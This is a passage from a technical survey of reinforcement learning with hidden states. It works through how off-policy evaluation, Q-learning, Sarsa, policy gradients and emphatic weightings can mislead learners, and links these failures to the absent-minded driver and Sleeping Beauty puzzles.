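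A simpler compromise is to correct only the recent past. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) weights each reward by the ratios for the current action and the k actions before it. The paper's motivating example is a health app that sends prompts at random with known probabilities, where the user's mood affects the response but isn't recorded. In the two-step example, k = 0 gives the wrong answer of 0 and k = 1 gives 2. As k grows, the bias shrinks exponentially, provided the effect of earlier states gradually fades, but the variance grows exponentially.

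Even with the best k, evaluation converges slowly. Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the target policy always takes one of them, and the environment loses about 18% of its dependence on the past at each step. By Hu and Wager's formula, the bound on the mean squared error then shrinks like the number of observed steps to the power −0.37. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 540 times as much data, whereas ten times as much is enough in a fully observed problem where the data cover the target policy's states well.

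Hu and Wager also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in general. The hard case in their proof is a sequence of hidden states. Repeating one action moves the learner through the sequence, and any other action returns it to the first state. Only the last state has a nonzero average reward, which is positive in one version of the environment and negative in another. A random behavior policy rarely reaches that state, and we can't tell from its data when it has.

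Chaudhari and colleagues also allow the product to include only the latest c ratios. They tested this on simulated pole balancing, a simplified Atari game and a simulator of sepsis treatment built from hospital records. For sepsis, the best version reduced 747 states to 16. Across twelve combinations of task and data size, the best setting always had a lower error than existing methods, and the median setting had a lower error in seven. But they found the best setting by comparing estimates with the true return, and have no reliable way to choose it when the true return is unknown.

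They also state that keeping c ratios causes no bias in the limit if the last c observations predict the next one as well as the entire sequence does. The two-step example shows that this condition isn't enough. Every run produces the same observations in the same order, so the condition holds with c = 1, but keeping only the latest ratio gives 0 when the correct answer is 2. The condition would have to include past actions too.

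### When the learner gathers its own data

Sinha and colleagues proved that the table of action values converges to a single limit when the behavior policy is fixed. When a learner acts on its own estimates, the weights on the hidden states behind each observation change as the table changes. Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, studied whether any table is then consistent with the data that acting on it produces.

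Even Monte Carlo estimation can go wrong here if the learner changes several choices at once. Suppose it gathers a large batch of data in the original two-step example, mostly following its current policy, and then switches to the action with the higher estimated value at each step. If the current policy is 1 then 0, which has a return of 0, changing only the first action would give 1 and changing only the second would give 2. Both changes look good, so the learner makes both and gets −2 from playing 0 then 1. After the next batch, both changes look good again, so the learner returns to 1 then 0 and the cycle repeats.

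van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, prevent such cycles by improving one time step at a time and reevaluating the policy after each change. They prove that the return never falls and that the process ends when no change at a single step would help. Where it ends depends on the order. From 1 then 0, improving the first step leads to 0 then 0, while improving the second leads to the best policy.

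A learner that records only observations has to collect new data after every such change, because each of its entries combines hidden-state values and occupancy weights in one number. If a simulator reveals the hidden states during training, the learner can estimate the two separately. It can then use importance sampling to update the weights and take many improvement steps with one batch.

van Zuijlen and Antunes tested this on a random problem with five hidden states, five observations, five actions and ten time steps, using 5,000 runs per batch. The version that saw the hidden states did best. The version that saw only observations needed about ten batches to produce comparable results, since it could improve only one time step per batch. A standard method that fitted action values to observations using all the data struggled to settle on a good policy. For the version that saw hidden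 states, a moderate amount of random exploration worked best. Random actions help to estimate every hidden state's action values, but data close to the current policy give better estimates of the weights.

A learner that bootstraps can move away from the best available policy even when its data are on-policy. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* analyzes a control problem in which the learner sees one coordinate and pushes it toward zero, while a hidden coordinate keeps disturbing it. The policy has one parameter, the strength of the push. At the best setting, 1.65, the cost is only 10.4% above that of an ideal controller. Six actor-critic learners started at this setting and gathered their own data, but all of them moved away from it, reaching about 4.82 after 1.2 million steps. On average, the updates increase the setting until it reaches 24.8, where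 the cost is 35% higher than at the best setting.

The disagreement comes from the bootstrapped value estimate, which can depend only on what the learner observes. The observed coordinate stays away from zero partly because of the hidden disturbance, so the estimate greatly exaggerates how quickly penalties rise with distance from zero, and the policy pushes too hard. Bootstrapping after more steps brings the learner back toward the best setting.

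Q-learning usually runs on data from its own ε-greedy policy, which makes it off-policy in its update but nearly on-policy in its weights. Suppose that the current greedy policy in the original two-step example is 1 then 1, and that the learner takes the other action 5% of the time at each step. Then p = 0.95, and the entries at the second step approach 0.05 and 1.8. Q-learning values the start at 1.8, and Sarsa, which includes the random actions, values it at 1.71. Q-learning on coin-toss data values it at 0.5. So Q-learning on its own data is much closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning on someone else's data. (A replay buffer moves its weights back toward those of older policies.)

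Being nearly on-policy can prevent serious mistakes. In the version with an extra 0.1 for starting with action 0, the source of the data has a large effect on the greedy policy that Q-learning produces:

| Who gathers the data | p | Second-step entries for 0 and 1 | Greedy policy | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed policy that tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 then 0 | 1.1 |
| a fixed policy that usually starts with 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 and 1.6 | 0 then 1 | −1.9 |
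| the Q-learner itself, with 5% random deviations | 0.05 | 0.95 and −1.8 | 0 then 0 | 1.1 |

The fixed policy starts with 1, the best first action, in nine runs out of ten, but learning from its data produces the worst of the four possible policies. This happens because the second-step entries in the table suit runs that start with 1, but the greedy policy starts with 0. A Q-learner that gathered its own data would soon get a return of −1.9 from this combination and switch to another policy. It would then stay at a return of 1.1, because its table doesn't show that starting with 1 could lead to a return of 2.

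## What each learner optimizes

In a fully observed problem, some policy is best from every state at once, so it doesn't matter how we weigh one state against another. With hidden states, such a policy may not exist. Singh and colleagues give an example with four hidden states, three observations and a single choice, in which any change to the policy that raises one observation's value lowers another's. The delivery robot can face the same conflict. Suppose it chooses between the ramp and the elevator at the building's entrance, and the elevator gives an immediate reward of 20. Taking the elevator more often raises the value of the entrance but lowers the value of "corridor", because it puts the robot in the south corridor more often. To call one policy better than another, we have to combine these values into one number.

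### Discounted values add up to average reward

One option is to weight each observation by how often runs start there, but Singh and colleagues thought this gave too much attention to the start of a process that never ends. They weighted each observation by how often it occurs in the long run. With V(o) as the true-value average, the total is

W = Σ P(o) V(o) = Σ P(o) P(s | o) v(s) = Σ P(s) v(s)

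Each v(s) is the mean reward for the next step plus γ times the mean value of the next state. Averaged over the long run, the rewards come to J, the average reward per step. The next states occur in the same long-run proportions as the current ones, because arrivals and visits balance, so their values average to W again. Therefore

W = J + γW, which gives W = J/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the weighted total is ten times the average reward for every policy. A policy that maximizes one therefore maximizes the other, and the discount factor doesn't affect the ranking of policies. In the two-state loop with p = 0.1, for example, the average reward is −0.64R and the value of the only observation is −6.4R.

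A policy can raise W by making the hidden states more valuable or by spending more time in the valuable ones. A learner that optimizes only the values and treats the weights as fixed therefore has a different objective from W.

### The slope of average reward

The next question is how J responds to a small change in a memoryless policy. For this we need *relative values*, which have no discount and measure how much more reward than average follows a given moment:

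q(s, a) = r(s, a) − J + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summing over s′

where v(s) is the mean of q(s, a) under the policy. Now let a new policy π′ run in the same environment, with long-run fractions P′ and average reward J′, and average q(s, a) − v(s) over its steps. The rewards contribute J′ and the subtracted constant contributes −J. The terms v(s′) and −v(s) cancel, again because arrivals and visits balance. What remains is

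J′ − J = Σ P′(s) P(o | s) π′(a | o) [q(s, a) − v(s)], summing over s, o and a

This is exact, but it contains the new policy's visits, and a learner with data from the old policy doesn't know those. A small change avoids the difficulty. Let π′ move a fraction ε of the way from π toward some other policy π₁. In each hidden state, the bracket averages to zero under the old policy, so the whole sum is proportional to ε. Using the old P in place of P′ then causes an error proportional only to ε². Collecting the hidden states behind each observation gives

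J′ − J ≈ ε Σ P(o) [π₁(a | o) − π(a | o)] Q(o, a), summing over o and a

Q(o, a) = Σ P(s | o) q(s, a), summing over s

Jaakkola and colleagues proved this as their policy improvement theorem. If the policy has an adjustable parameter θ, the same argument gives the *policy gradient*, the slope of average reward with respect to that parameter:

dJ/dθ = Σ P(o) [dπ(a | o)/dθ] Q(o, a), summing over o and a

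The gradient therefore requires the average of the true values under on-policy weights, so even a learner that had every hidden state's value would have to average them this way. *A Function Approximation Approach to Estimation of Policy Gradient for POMDP* (Yu, 2012) derives the formula by starting with the gradient as an average of q(s, a) multiplied by a factor. Because that factor depends only on the observation and the action, replacing q(s, a) with its mean for each observation and action leaves the gradient unchanged.

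At a local optimum, all the actions that the policy uses at an observation have the same Q(o, a), and no unused action has a higher one. Otherwise, shifting a small amount of probability to the better action would improve the policy.

The reverse doesn't hold. In the two-step example with the forgotten choice, suppose the learner starts with action 1 on 60% of runs and chooses 1 at the second step on 20%. All four true-value averages and the expected reward are then 0.4. But raising the two probabilities to 70% and 30% increases the expected reward to 0.45. Points that meet the condition have zero slope, but some of them are saddle points.

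### Checking the slope on the two-state loop

In the loop, the average reward is p times the mean reward for A plus 1 − p times the mean reward for B:

J = p(1 − 2p)R + (1 − p)(2p − 1)R = −(1 − 2p)²R

Its slope is 4(1 − 2p)R. With one observation and two actions, this slope should equal Q(A) − Q(B) by the gradient formula. The immediate rewards differ by 2(1 − 2p)R. The rest of the difference comes from the next state, which is always 1b after A and 1a after B. The relative values of those states also differ by 2(1 − 2p)R, so the total is 4(1 − 2p)R, which matches the slope.

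A bootstrapping rule captures only the first half. It uses one value for the next observation regardless of the hidden state, so its two entries differ by 2(1 − 2p)R.

| p | Average reward | Slope | Gap between true-value averages | Gap between bootstrapped entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.64R | 3.2R | 3.2R | 1.6R |
| 0.3 | −0.16R | 1.6R | 1.6R | 0.8R |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.64R | −3.2R | −3.2R | −1.6R |

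A learner that shifted p in proportion to the bootstrapped gap would still move in the right direction, at half speed, and stop at the best memoryless policy. This works because the missing half of the gap happens to have the same sign as the half that the table records.

Now suppose the states and moves stay the same, but every step in 1b gives a reward of 5 and choosing A subtracts 1. If the environment spends a fraction p of its time in 1b, the average reward is 5p − p = 4p, so always choosing A is best. The true-value averages are higher for A by 4. The bootstrapped entries are higher for B by 1 at every p, because they include the subtracted 1 but not the resulting move to 1b. Following them leads to p = 0, the worst policy available.

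Yu's bound on such errors in TD(λ) depends on how well the learner's features can fit the averages and how much q(s, a) varies among the hidden states behind the same observation and action. Yu calls the second term "a penalty for not observing states". Its coefficient goes to zero as λ approaches 1, when the method relies on real rewards instead of table entries. For smaller λ, the error can exceed the gap between two actions' values.

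Monte Carlo estimates avoid this bias. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a variant of the method that Jaakkola and colleagues had proposed. In the two-state loop, its probabilities started at 0.1 and 0.9 and both approached one half. They also tried it on assigning jobs to three servers, where the learner sees only the type of the waiting job. The learned random policy placed 95% of jobs, compared with 87% for the best deterministic memoryless policy. In a small grid world, the learned policy earned an average reward of 0.047 per step, compared with 0.024 for the best deterministic one. These figures come from single runs, but Williams and Singh say repeated runs gave similar results.

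### When a visit happens

Many tasks have a start, and what matters there is the discounted return from the start of a run. Pendrith and McGarity compared two policies that differ at only one observation o. If h is a history that leads to the first visit to o, p(h) its probability and |h| its length, the difference in their returns from the start is

Σ p(h) γ^|h| [U′(h) − U(h)], summing over histories h

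where U(h) and U′(h) are the expected returns after h under the old and new policies. Nothing before the first visit enters the formula, because the policies agree up to that point.

When γ = 1, the factor γ^|h| disappears, which is why undiscounted first-visit Monte Carlo estimation keeps an optimal memoryless policy stable.

With γ below 1, a late visit should count for less than an early one. The table correctly discounts each return from the moment of the visit, but its average gives all visits equal weight because the data don't record when each one happened. As a result, in the paper's example with a short and a long route, a learner that starts with the best policy switches away from it.

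Deep reinforcement learning has the same gap. The gradient of the discounted return from the start of a run is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × [d ln π(aₜ | sₜ)/dθ] × q(sₜ, aₜ), summing over time steps t

where q is discounted in the usual way. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and SAC. All eight leave out the factor γᵗ, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them points this out.

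Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the learner gets a reward of 1 if it takes the right action twice in a row. Let x and y be the probabilities of the two right actions, each with its own parameter. The return is γxy, and the true gradient has a factor of γ in both components. The shortened update keeps the γ in the first component but drops it from the second. If the update were a gradient, the derivative of its first component with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to the first parameter. Here one is γ times the other, so the update is not the gradient of any function.

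They also give an example in which the update approaches the worst policy. The learner must use the same action probabilities at every step, as it would if all the states looked alike. At the first step, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. At the next step, action 1 gives −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 gives 2 and leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 earns 99 in total, and always choosing action 2 earns −99.

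With γ = 0, a true discounted learner maximizes only the first reward, so it chooses action 1. The shortened update weights both decisions equally. Action 1 is better by 2 at the first decision but appears worse by 4 at the second, because γ = 0 excludes later rewards. The update therefore raises the probability of action 2 until the policy is the worst possible, with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 if the runs are long enough.

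One might hope that the shortened update follows average reward instead, because W = J/(1 − γ) also combines discounted values with undiscounted visits. But the slope of W has two parts, and the update includes only one. In the loop with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the slope of W is 32R. Of this, 30.4R comes from changes in the hidden states' values, and 1.6R comes from the environment spending more time in 1b. The shortened update captures the 30.4R. The missing part is small here, and in a continuing task it becomes negligible as γ approaches 1, so the update is then close to the gradient of average reward. (Nota and Thomas's theorem is about exact on-policy updates in tasks with runs that end, and they don't claim that PPO or SAC as a whole will fail in this way. Why these methods work as well as they do is still an open question.)

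### Weights frozen at the behavior policy

Q-learning with a fixed behavior policy finds the best policy in the averaged MDP whose weights come from that behavior policy. The greedy policy visits the hidden states in different proportions, so once it takes over, the real environment no longer behaves like this averaged MDP.

In the two-state loop with p = 0.9, the averaged MDP has one state, in which B gives a mean reward of 0.8R. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning assigns B a value of 8R, and its greedy policy chooses B at every step. Under this policy, the learner gets stuck in 1a, for a return of −10R.

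The same table would have been useful for a small change. Choosing B slightly more often, so that p falls from 0.9 to 0.8, raises the average reward from −0.64R to −0.36R. The policy gradient formula promises no more than this, since it drops terms of order ε². Q-learning's greedy policy changes the probabilities all the way, and those terms are then no longer small. (In rewire-robust environments, a suitable choice of weights makes the full jump safe, which is why Committed Q-learning works there.)

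Off-policy actor-critic methods often have a different objective. Their *excursion objective* is

Σ P_b(s) v_π(s), summing over hidden states s

where P_b(s) is the behavior policy's long-run fraction and v_π(s) is the true value under the target policy. It measures the expected return if the learner stops following the behavior policy at a random moment and follows the target policy from there. The environment's real dynamics apply after the switch, so this is a situation that a learner could actually face.

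The right way to weight states depends on the task. Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, consider weighting states by how often the old policy visits them suitable for a skill that the learner will start in the middle of other activity. If the new policy will replace the old one from the start of each run, they recommend weighting states by how often runs start there. Their general objective covers both cases by multiplying each state's weight by an adjustable "interest".

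### The emphatic correction

Even with the excursion objective settled, many algorithms follow the wrong slope. In 2012, Degris, White and Sutton introduced Off-PAC, an actor-critic method that weights each state's contribution to the policy update by P_b(s). An erratum later restricted their gradient theorem to policies with separate parameters for every state, which rules out aliasing. Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, derived the weights that the true gradient needs:

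m(s′) = P_b(s′) + γ Σ m(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summing over s and a

When every state has an interest of 1, a state's *emphatic weight* is its share of the behavior policy's visits plus a discounted contribution from every state that leads to it under the target policy. A decision in that state affects excursions that begin there and those that arrive later.

The counterexample has a start state S0 and two states, S1 and S2, that give the policy the same observation. At S0, action A0 leads to S1 and A1 leads to S2, both with no reward. The next action ends the run, and its reward is 2 for A0 at S1, 1 for A1 at S2, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A0 earns 2 per run and always choosing A1 earns 1.

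The behavior policy chooses A1 three times in four, so in the long run it spends 0.5 of its time in S0, 0.125 in S1 and 0.375 in S2. The target policy starts close to the best one, choosing A0 with probability 0.9 in every state. Without discounting within a run, the emphatic weight of S1 is 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.575, and that of S2 is 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.425.

| Source of the weights | Weights on S1 and S2 | Mean reward for A0 | Mean reward for A1 |
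|---|---|---|---|
| Visits of the behavior policy | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Emphatic weights | 0.575 and 0.425 | 1.15 | 0.425 |
| Visits of the target policy | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

Off-PAC's weights favor A1 in the shared observation. As the policy shifts toward A1 there, S1 becomes less valuable, so going to S2 eventually looks better from the start state. In the experiment, the learner had exact action values and began with a nearly optimal policy, but it ended up choosing A1 everywhere. With emphatic weights, it reached the optimum. Graves and colleagues later proved that in this example the uncorrected update moves the policy away even from the optimum. They added an entropy bonus so that the best policy would have finite parameters.

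The corrected method is still only a local search. A target policy that starts very close to always choosing A1 would stay there, because its emphatic weights would also favor A1.

Estimating the weights is hard, too. The original method multiplies importance sampling ratios along the run, so the estimates can have high variance. They also lag behind a target policy that keeps changing. In a version of the example with eleven states, the learner with estimated weights did worse than one with exact weights. With continuous actions, it did no better than an uncorrected method. Graves and colleagues estimated the weights directly instead, and their version did at least as well as Off-PAC in all their tests, including two standard control tasks and a partially observable one with images.

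Uncorrected methods often succeed because, when the policy can choose freely in every state, each state can have its own best action and the weights mostly affect the speed of learning. When two states with different best actions have to share one policy, which is the usual problem with aliasing, the weights determine the outcome.

### Greedy steps on on-policy values

When a learner collects data with the policy it is evaluating, the data match that policy only until the learner changes it. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, studied learners that repeatedly evaluate their current policy and then switch to the action that looks best one step ahead. Such a learner can settle on the worst policy available to it.

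Their example has one decision, at the start, between a left and a right path. Each path has two more states:

| Path | First state | Reward for leaving it | Second state | Reward for leaving it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | red | 1 | blue | −1 | 0 |
| Right | blue | −1 | red | 3 | 2 |

The learner sees only the colors, and the first step gives no reward. If it always goes right, it values blue at 2 and red at 3, the exact values of the states it visits. Looking one step ahead from the start, it finds that left leads to red, worth 3, and right leads to blue, worth 2, so it switches to left. It now values red at 0 and blue at −1, so left still looks better and it keeps going left.

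Starting from a random policy doesn't help. If the learner goes right with probability ρ, red is worth 3ρ on average and blue is worth 3ρ − 1, so left looks better by 1 at every ρ. With one rearrangement of the rewards along the two paths, each policy makes the other look better, so the learner alternates between them forever, and with another it keeps whichever policy it started with.

The look-ahead causes the error because it uses the value of a color to evaluate a hidden state that the current policy never visits. Bootstrapping doesn't cause it, since the values above are averages of complete returns. A Monte Carlo table of action values for the start would give 2 for right and 0 for left. Young and Sutton therefore exempt policy gradient methods based on complete returns, which can get stuck at a local optimum but are not driven away from the best policy.

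Q-learning and two actor-critic methods each ran 30 times on the example, and all three consistently ended with the inferior policy. Q-learning at first moved toward the better policy and then abruptly turned away. A deep Q-network was also trained on inputs that never looked exactly alike. With four hidden units, it learned to perform well, though slowly. With two, it couldn't represent all the values separately, and 23 of 30 runs settled on values that favored the inferior policy. The other seven kept switching. A network that is too small can therefore produce the effects of aliasing even when the sensors are good enough.

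### Defining an action by the policy it creates

A greedy learner could avoid these errors if each table entry measured the return of the policy that would result from the change. In *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001), the value of action a at observation o is the expected reward from the first visit to o until the end of the run, under three conventions:

- The learner takes a at every visit to o in that run, not only the first.
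- It follows the current policy at all other observations.
- The discount runs from the start of the run, not from the visit.

The discount convention restores the factor γ^|h| in Pendrith and McGarity's formula. It therefore ranks the actions correctly in their example with two routes.

The rule about repeated visits solves a problem that remains even without discounting. Suppose a run has two steps with the same observation at both. Choosing action 0 twice gives a total of 0, choosing action 1 twice gives 1, and choosing one of each gives 2. Of the two deterministic policies, always choosing 1 is better. But when a learner following that policy occasionally tries 0, it usually does so at only one of the two steps, so it gets 2 instead of 1. It then switches to 0, and trying 1 looks better for the same reason. Perkins proved that in problems with this structure, ε-greedy Sarsa(λ) can't settle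 on either policy for any λ, including λ = 1, if ε is small enough. Under Perkins's definition, actions 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1 whichever policy the learner follows, so it keeps choosing 1.

In general, changing a policy's action at one observation o changes its return by the probability of reaching o times the new action's value minus the old one's. A deterministic policy is therefore greedy for its own values exactly when no change at a single observation would improve it. Neither Q-learning nor Sarsa has this property.

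Perkins estimates the values with Monte Carlo runs. Some runs follow the current policy and update the entries for all the policy's own actions. Each of the others tests one alternative action at one observation for the whole run and updates only that entry. The main drawback is that an ordinary learner can use one run to try different actions at many observations. Updates also have to wait until a run ends, and every change of policy makes the old estimates out of date.

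In a grid world with eleven open squares, where the learner senses only whether the squares to its left and right are open, all 100 runs had settled on a locally optimal memoryless policy by episode 4,551. When the policy could also depend on the previous observation, the last run took about 3.6 million episodes to settle. Average policy quality came close to its final level much sooner, after about 1,000 episodes for memoryless policies and 10,000 for those that used the previous observation.

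Perkins proved that any policy the method settles on is locally optimal, but only conjectured that the method always settles. A locally optimal policy can still be poor. In the two-step example, the method can stop at 0 then 0, which earns half as much as 1 then 1. The method is also limited to deterministic policies. In the problem with two identical-looking steps, it stops at a return of 1, whereas a memoryless policy that chooses action 1 with probability 2/3 earns 4/3.

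## The absent-minded driver

When the same observation comes up twice in a run, choosing at random can beat every fixed choice, as in Perkins's problem with two identical-looking steps. Game theorists know nearly the same problem as the absent-minded driver. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

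If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

J = p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

Always leaving pays 0, never leaving pays 1, and tossing a coin pays 1.25. The best plan is p = 2/3, which pays 4/3. (Perkins's problem has the same formula.)

Suppose the driver can't randomize, so he plans at the bar never to leave the highway. When he sees an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2, while staying on the highway is worth only 1. But if he is the kind of driver who leaves, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit and he should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein thought it paradoxical that leaving could look better at the exit than it did at the bar, since his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing new. He already knew at the bar that he would reach an exit.

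### Where the driver thinks he is

The driver has two hidden states, the first exit and the second, and one observation. He sees the first exit once per trip and the second p times on average, so the occupancy weights are

first exit: 1/(1 + p)

second exit: p/(1 + p)

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the driver should use these weights as his beliefs about where he is. If he made the trip many times, they would be the long-run shares of his visits to each exit. With p = 2/3, he would be 60% sure that he was at the first exit.

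Philosophers disagree about such beliefs, mostly because of a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep, and a fair coin determines whether experimenters wake her once (heads) or twice (tails). If they wake her twice, a drug erases her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how likely is heads? "Thirders" answer 1/3, because on average one waking in three follows heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she already knew that she would wake up. The occupancy weights are thirder beliefs. A halfer version keeps the probability of each whole trip and divides it equally among the exits the driver sees on that trip. The probability of being at the first exit is then 1 − p/2, or 2/3 when p = 2/3.

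*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) tests the visit-based beliefs with bets. A passenger rides in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, which the passenger can't tell apart. At every exit, someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip, the chance of that is 1/4, so a ticket has an expected loss of $5. At an exit, the visit-based beliefs are 2/3 for the first exit and 1/3 for the second, which raise the chance to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and give the ticket an expected gain of $3.33.

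Buying at every exit makes money on average. The passenger loses $30 half the time, loses $60 a quarter of the time and wins $140 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5 per trip. The passenger buys an average of 1.5 tickets per trip, so the average gain per ticket is $3.33. The beliefs give the right price per ticket because a trip with two tickets counts twice.

### Changing one choice or both

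What the driver should do depends on his beliefs and on what exactly he is choosing. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do at that exit. He takes his behavior at the other exit as given, though he knows that the same reasoning applies there.

With p = 2/3, the second exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, so his options are:

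| Where he is | Weight | Leave | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Second exit | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| True-value average | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At p = 2/3 the two actions have equal value, so the driver has no reason to change his plan. In general, continuing is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving, which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when p is above it. A learner that estimated these averages by every-visit Monte Carlo and gradually shifted toward the better action would therefore settle at the best plan.

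When the driver continues exactly two times in three, continuing and leaving are equally good. In a comment on *The absent-minded variations*, a story about the puzzle, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor explains that this tie tests a whole policy rather than picking an action, as in a game where both players have to randomize. If the driver broke the tie by always leaving, his beliefs and values would change, and leaving would no longer be as good as continuing. A learner that always switches to whichever action looks better therefore swings between the extremes, as Whitehead and Ballard's did. Wei Dai notes in his blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* that neither always continuing nor always leaving passes the test here.

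Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who thinks he is choosing p for the rest of the trip. Suppose he left the bar with p = 2/3 and is 60% sure that he is at the first exit. He then looks for the new probability x that maximizes

0.6 × (4x − 3x²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3x)

The answer is x = 1/3, so he wants to drop his plan. But if his plan had been 1/3, he would be 75% sure of being at the first exit, and he would prefer 1/2. The only plan he would keep is p = 4/9, with an expected payoff of about 1.19.

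The driver mistakenly counts the choice at the second exit twice, once as part of the future from the first exit and once as the present choice at the second. He is maximizing the excursion objective of off-policy actor-critic methods, without discounting. A learner that followed the slope of this objective and kept gathering new data would also end up at 4/9.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) review the replies to their puzzle and say they still have no firm view. Itzhak Gilboa treats the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to go first. That game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always continues and the other always leaves, for an average payoff of 2, which a driver with a single policy can't achieve. Joseph Halpern has the driver reconsider his plan only at the first exit, which makes continuing with probability 2/3 stable.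 Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify, because a driver who can't tell the exits apart would also reconsider at the second.

They also object to treating a change at this exit as uninformative about the next, since the driver will soon be in an identical situation. In one of their examples, a computer program chooses for him at each exit. He can then let it carry out its choice or replace it with a program that continues with some other fixed probability. A replacement made at the first exit also controls the second, so the driver can change both choices. If he starts with the best plan and uses visit-based beliefs, he would accept a replacement that continues with probability 1/3. But a driver who accepts at the second exit would have accepted at the first, so his average payoff would be 1 instead of 4/3.

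An ε-greedy learner usually deviates at only one exit per trip, so its data measure changes at a single visit.

### What bootstrapping does to the driver

The numbers for Sarsa and Q-learning below come from the equations for the averaged MDP, not from the literature on the driver.

Leaving ends the trip, so Sarsa's entry for it is still 4p/(1 + p). Continuing from the second exit pays 1. Continuing from the first leads to another exit, and Sarsa credits it with V, the table's single value for seeing an exit:

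Q(continue) = (p + V)/(1 + p)

The driver always enters this observation at the first exit, so V is the entrance average, 4p − 3p². This gives

Q(continue) − Q(leave) = p(1 − 3p)/(1 + p)

The entries tie at p = 1/3, which pays 1. A learner that shifts gradually toward the higher entry settles there, and does no better than a driver who never leaves. (They also tie at p = 0, but any exploration moves the learner away from that point.)

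Under the best plan, Sarsa's entries are 1.6 for leaving and 1.2 for continuing. Continuing from the first exit takes the driver to the second, where the average payoff is 2, but Sarsa's update uses only 4/3, the average for a whole trip, as if the driver might have to start over.

The value of 4/3 is still the right one for deciding, at the bar, whether to make the trip. Suppose the bar has a room for the night that is worth 1.5. The driver should take it, because the trip is worth only 4/3. The true-value average for an exit is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.6, so a look-ahead from the bar that used this average would make him choose the trip. Sarsa's V would therefore lead to the right decision at the bar, even though its action values lead to the wrong one on the road.

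Q-learning with a fixed behavior policy has the same entry for leaving, 4p/(1 + p). If continuing has the higher entry, that entry is 1, the payoff for never leaving. Leaving has the higher entry when p is above 1/3, because 4p/(1 + p) is then more than 1.

| Behavior policy's p | Its payoff | Entry for leaving | Entry for continuing | Greedy policy | Greedy payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1 | never leave | 1 |
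| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 | always leave | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.36 | always leave | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.17 | 1.89 | 1.47 | always leave | 0 |

When the behavior policy is a coin toss, the table's value for leaving is 4/3, but a driver who always leaves gets 0. The value is too high because a third of the visits in the data are to the second exit, where leaving pays 4, and a driver who always leaves never reaches that exit. Acting greedily on data from the best memoryless policy also produces the worst policy, although data from a policy that earns only 0.68 lead to the best fixed choice.

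If the Q-learner gathers its own data with 5% random deviations, it doesn't settle on either action, because continuing looks better when it usually leaves (p = 0.05) and leaving looks better when it usually continues (p = 0.95).

Committed Q-learning avoids these errors because it keeps one rule for as long as the observation stays the same, which here means the whole trip. Suppose it can choose among three rules: leave, continue, and continue with probability 2/3. The weights for each rule are then those of a driver who always uses it. The entries approach 0 for leaving, 7/6 for continuing and 4/3 for the random rule, so the greedy policy is the best plan. The entry for continuing is higher than 1 because the update uses the value of following the best rule from the next exit on.

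If the menu has only the two fixed actions, the method learns never to leave. A probability near 2/3 is enough for a payoff close to the maximum of 4/3. Continuing with probability p gives a payoff of 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², so a menu with probabilities spaced 0.1 apart would include 0.7, which gives 1.33.

### Why the best plan is always stable

The tie at p = 2/3 is an instance of a general theorem. Take any problem with a finite number of steps and a reasoner who has no memory beyond the current observation. Give this reasoner two habits:

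- The reasoner uses the occupancy weights, counting every visit, as beliefs about the hidden state.
- The reasoner evaluates an action by imagining it at this visit only, with the current policy everywhere else.

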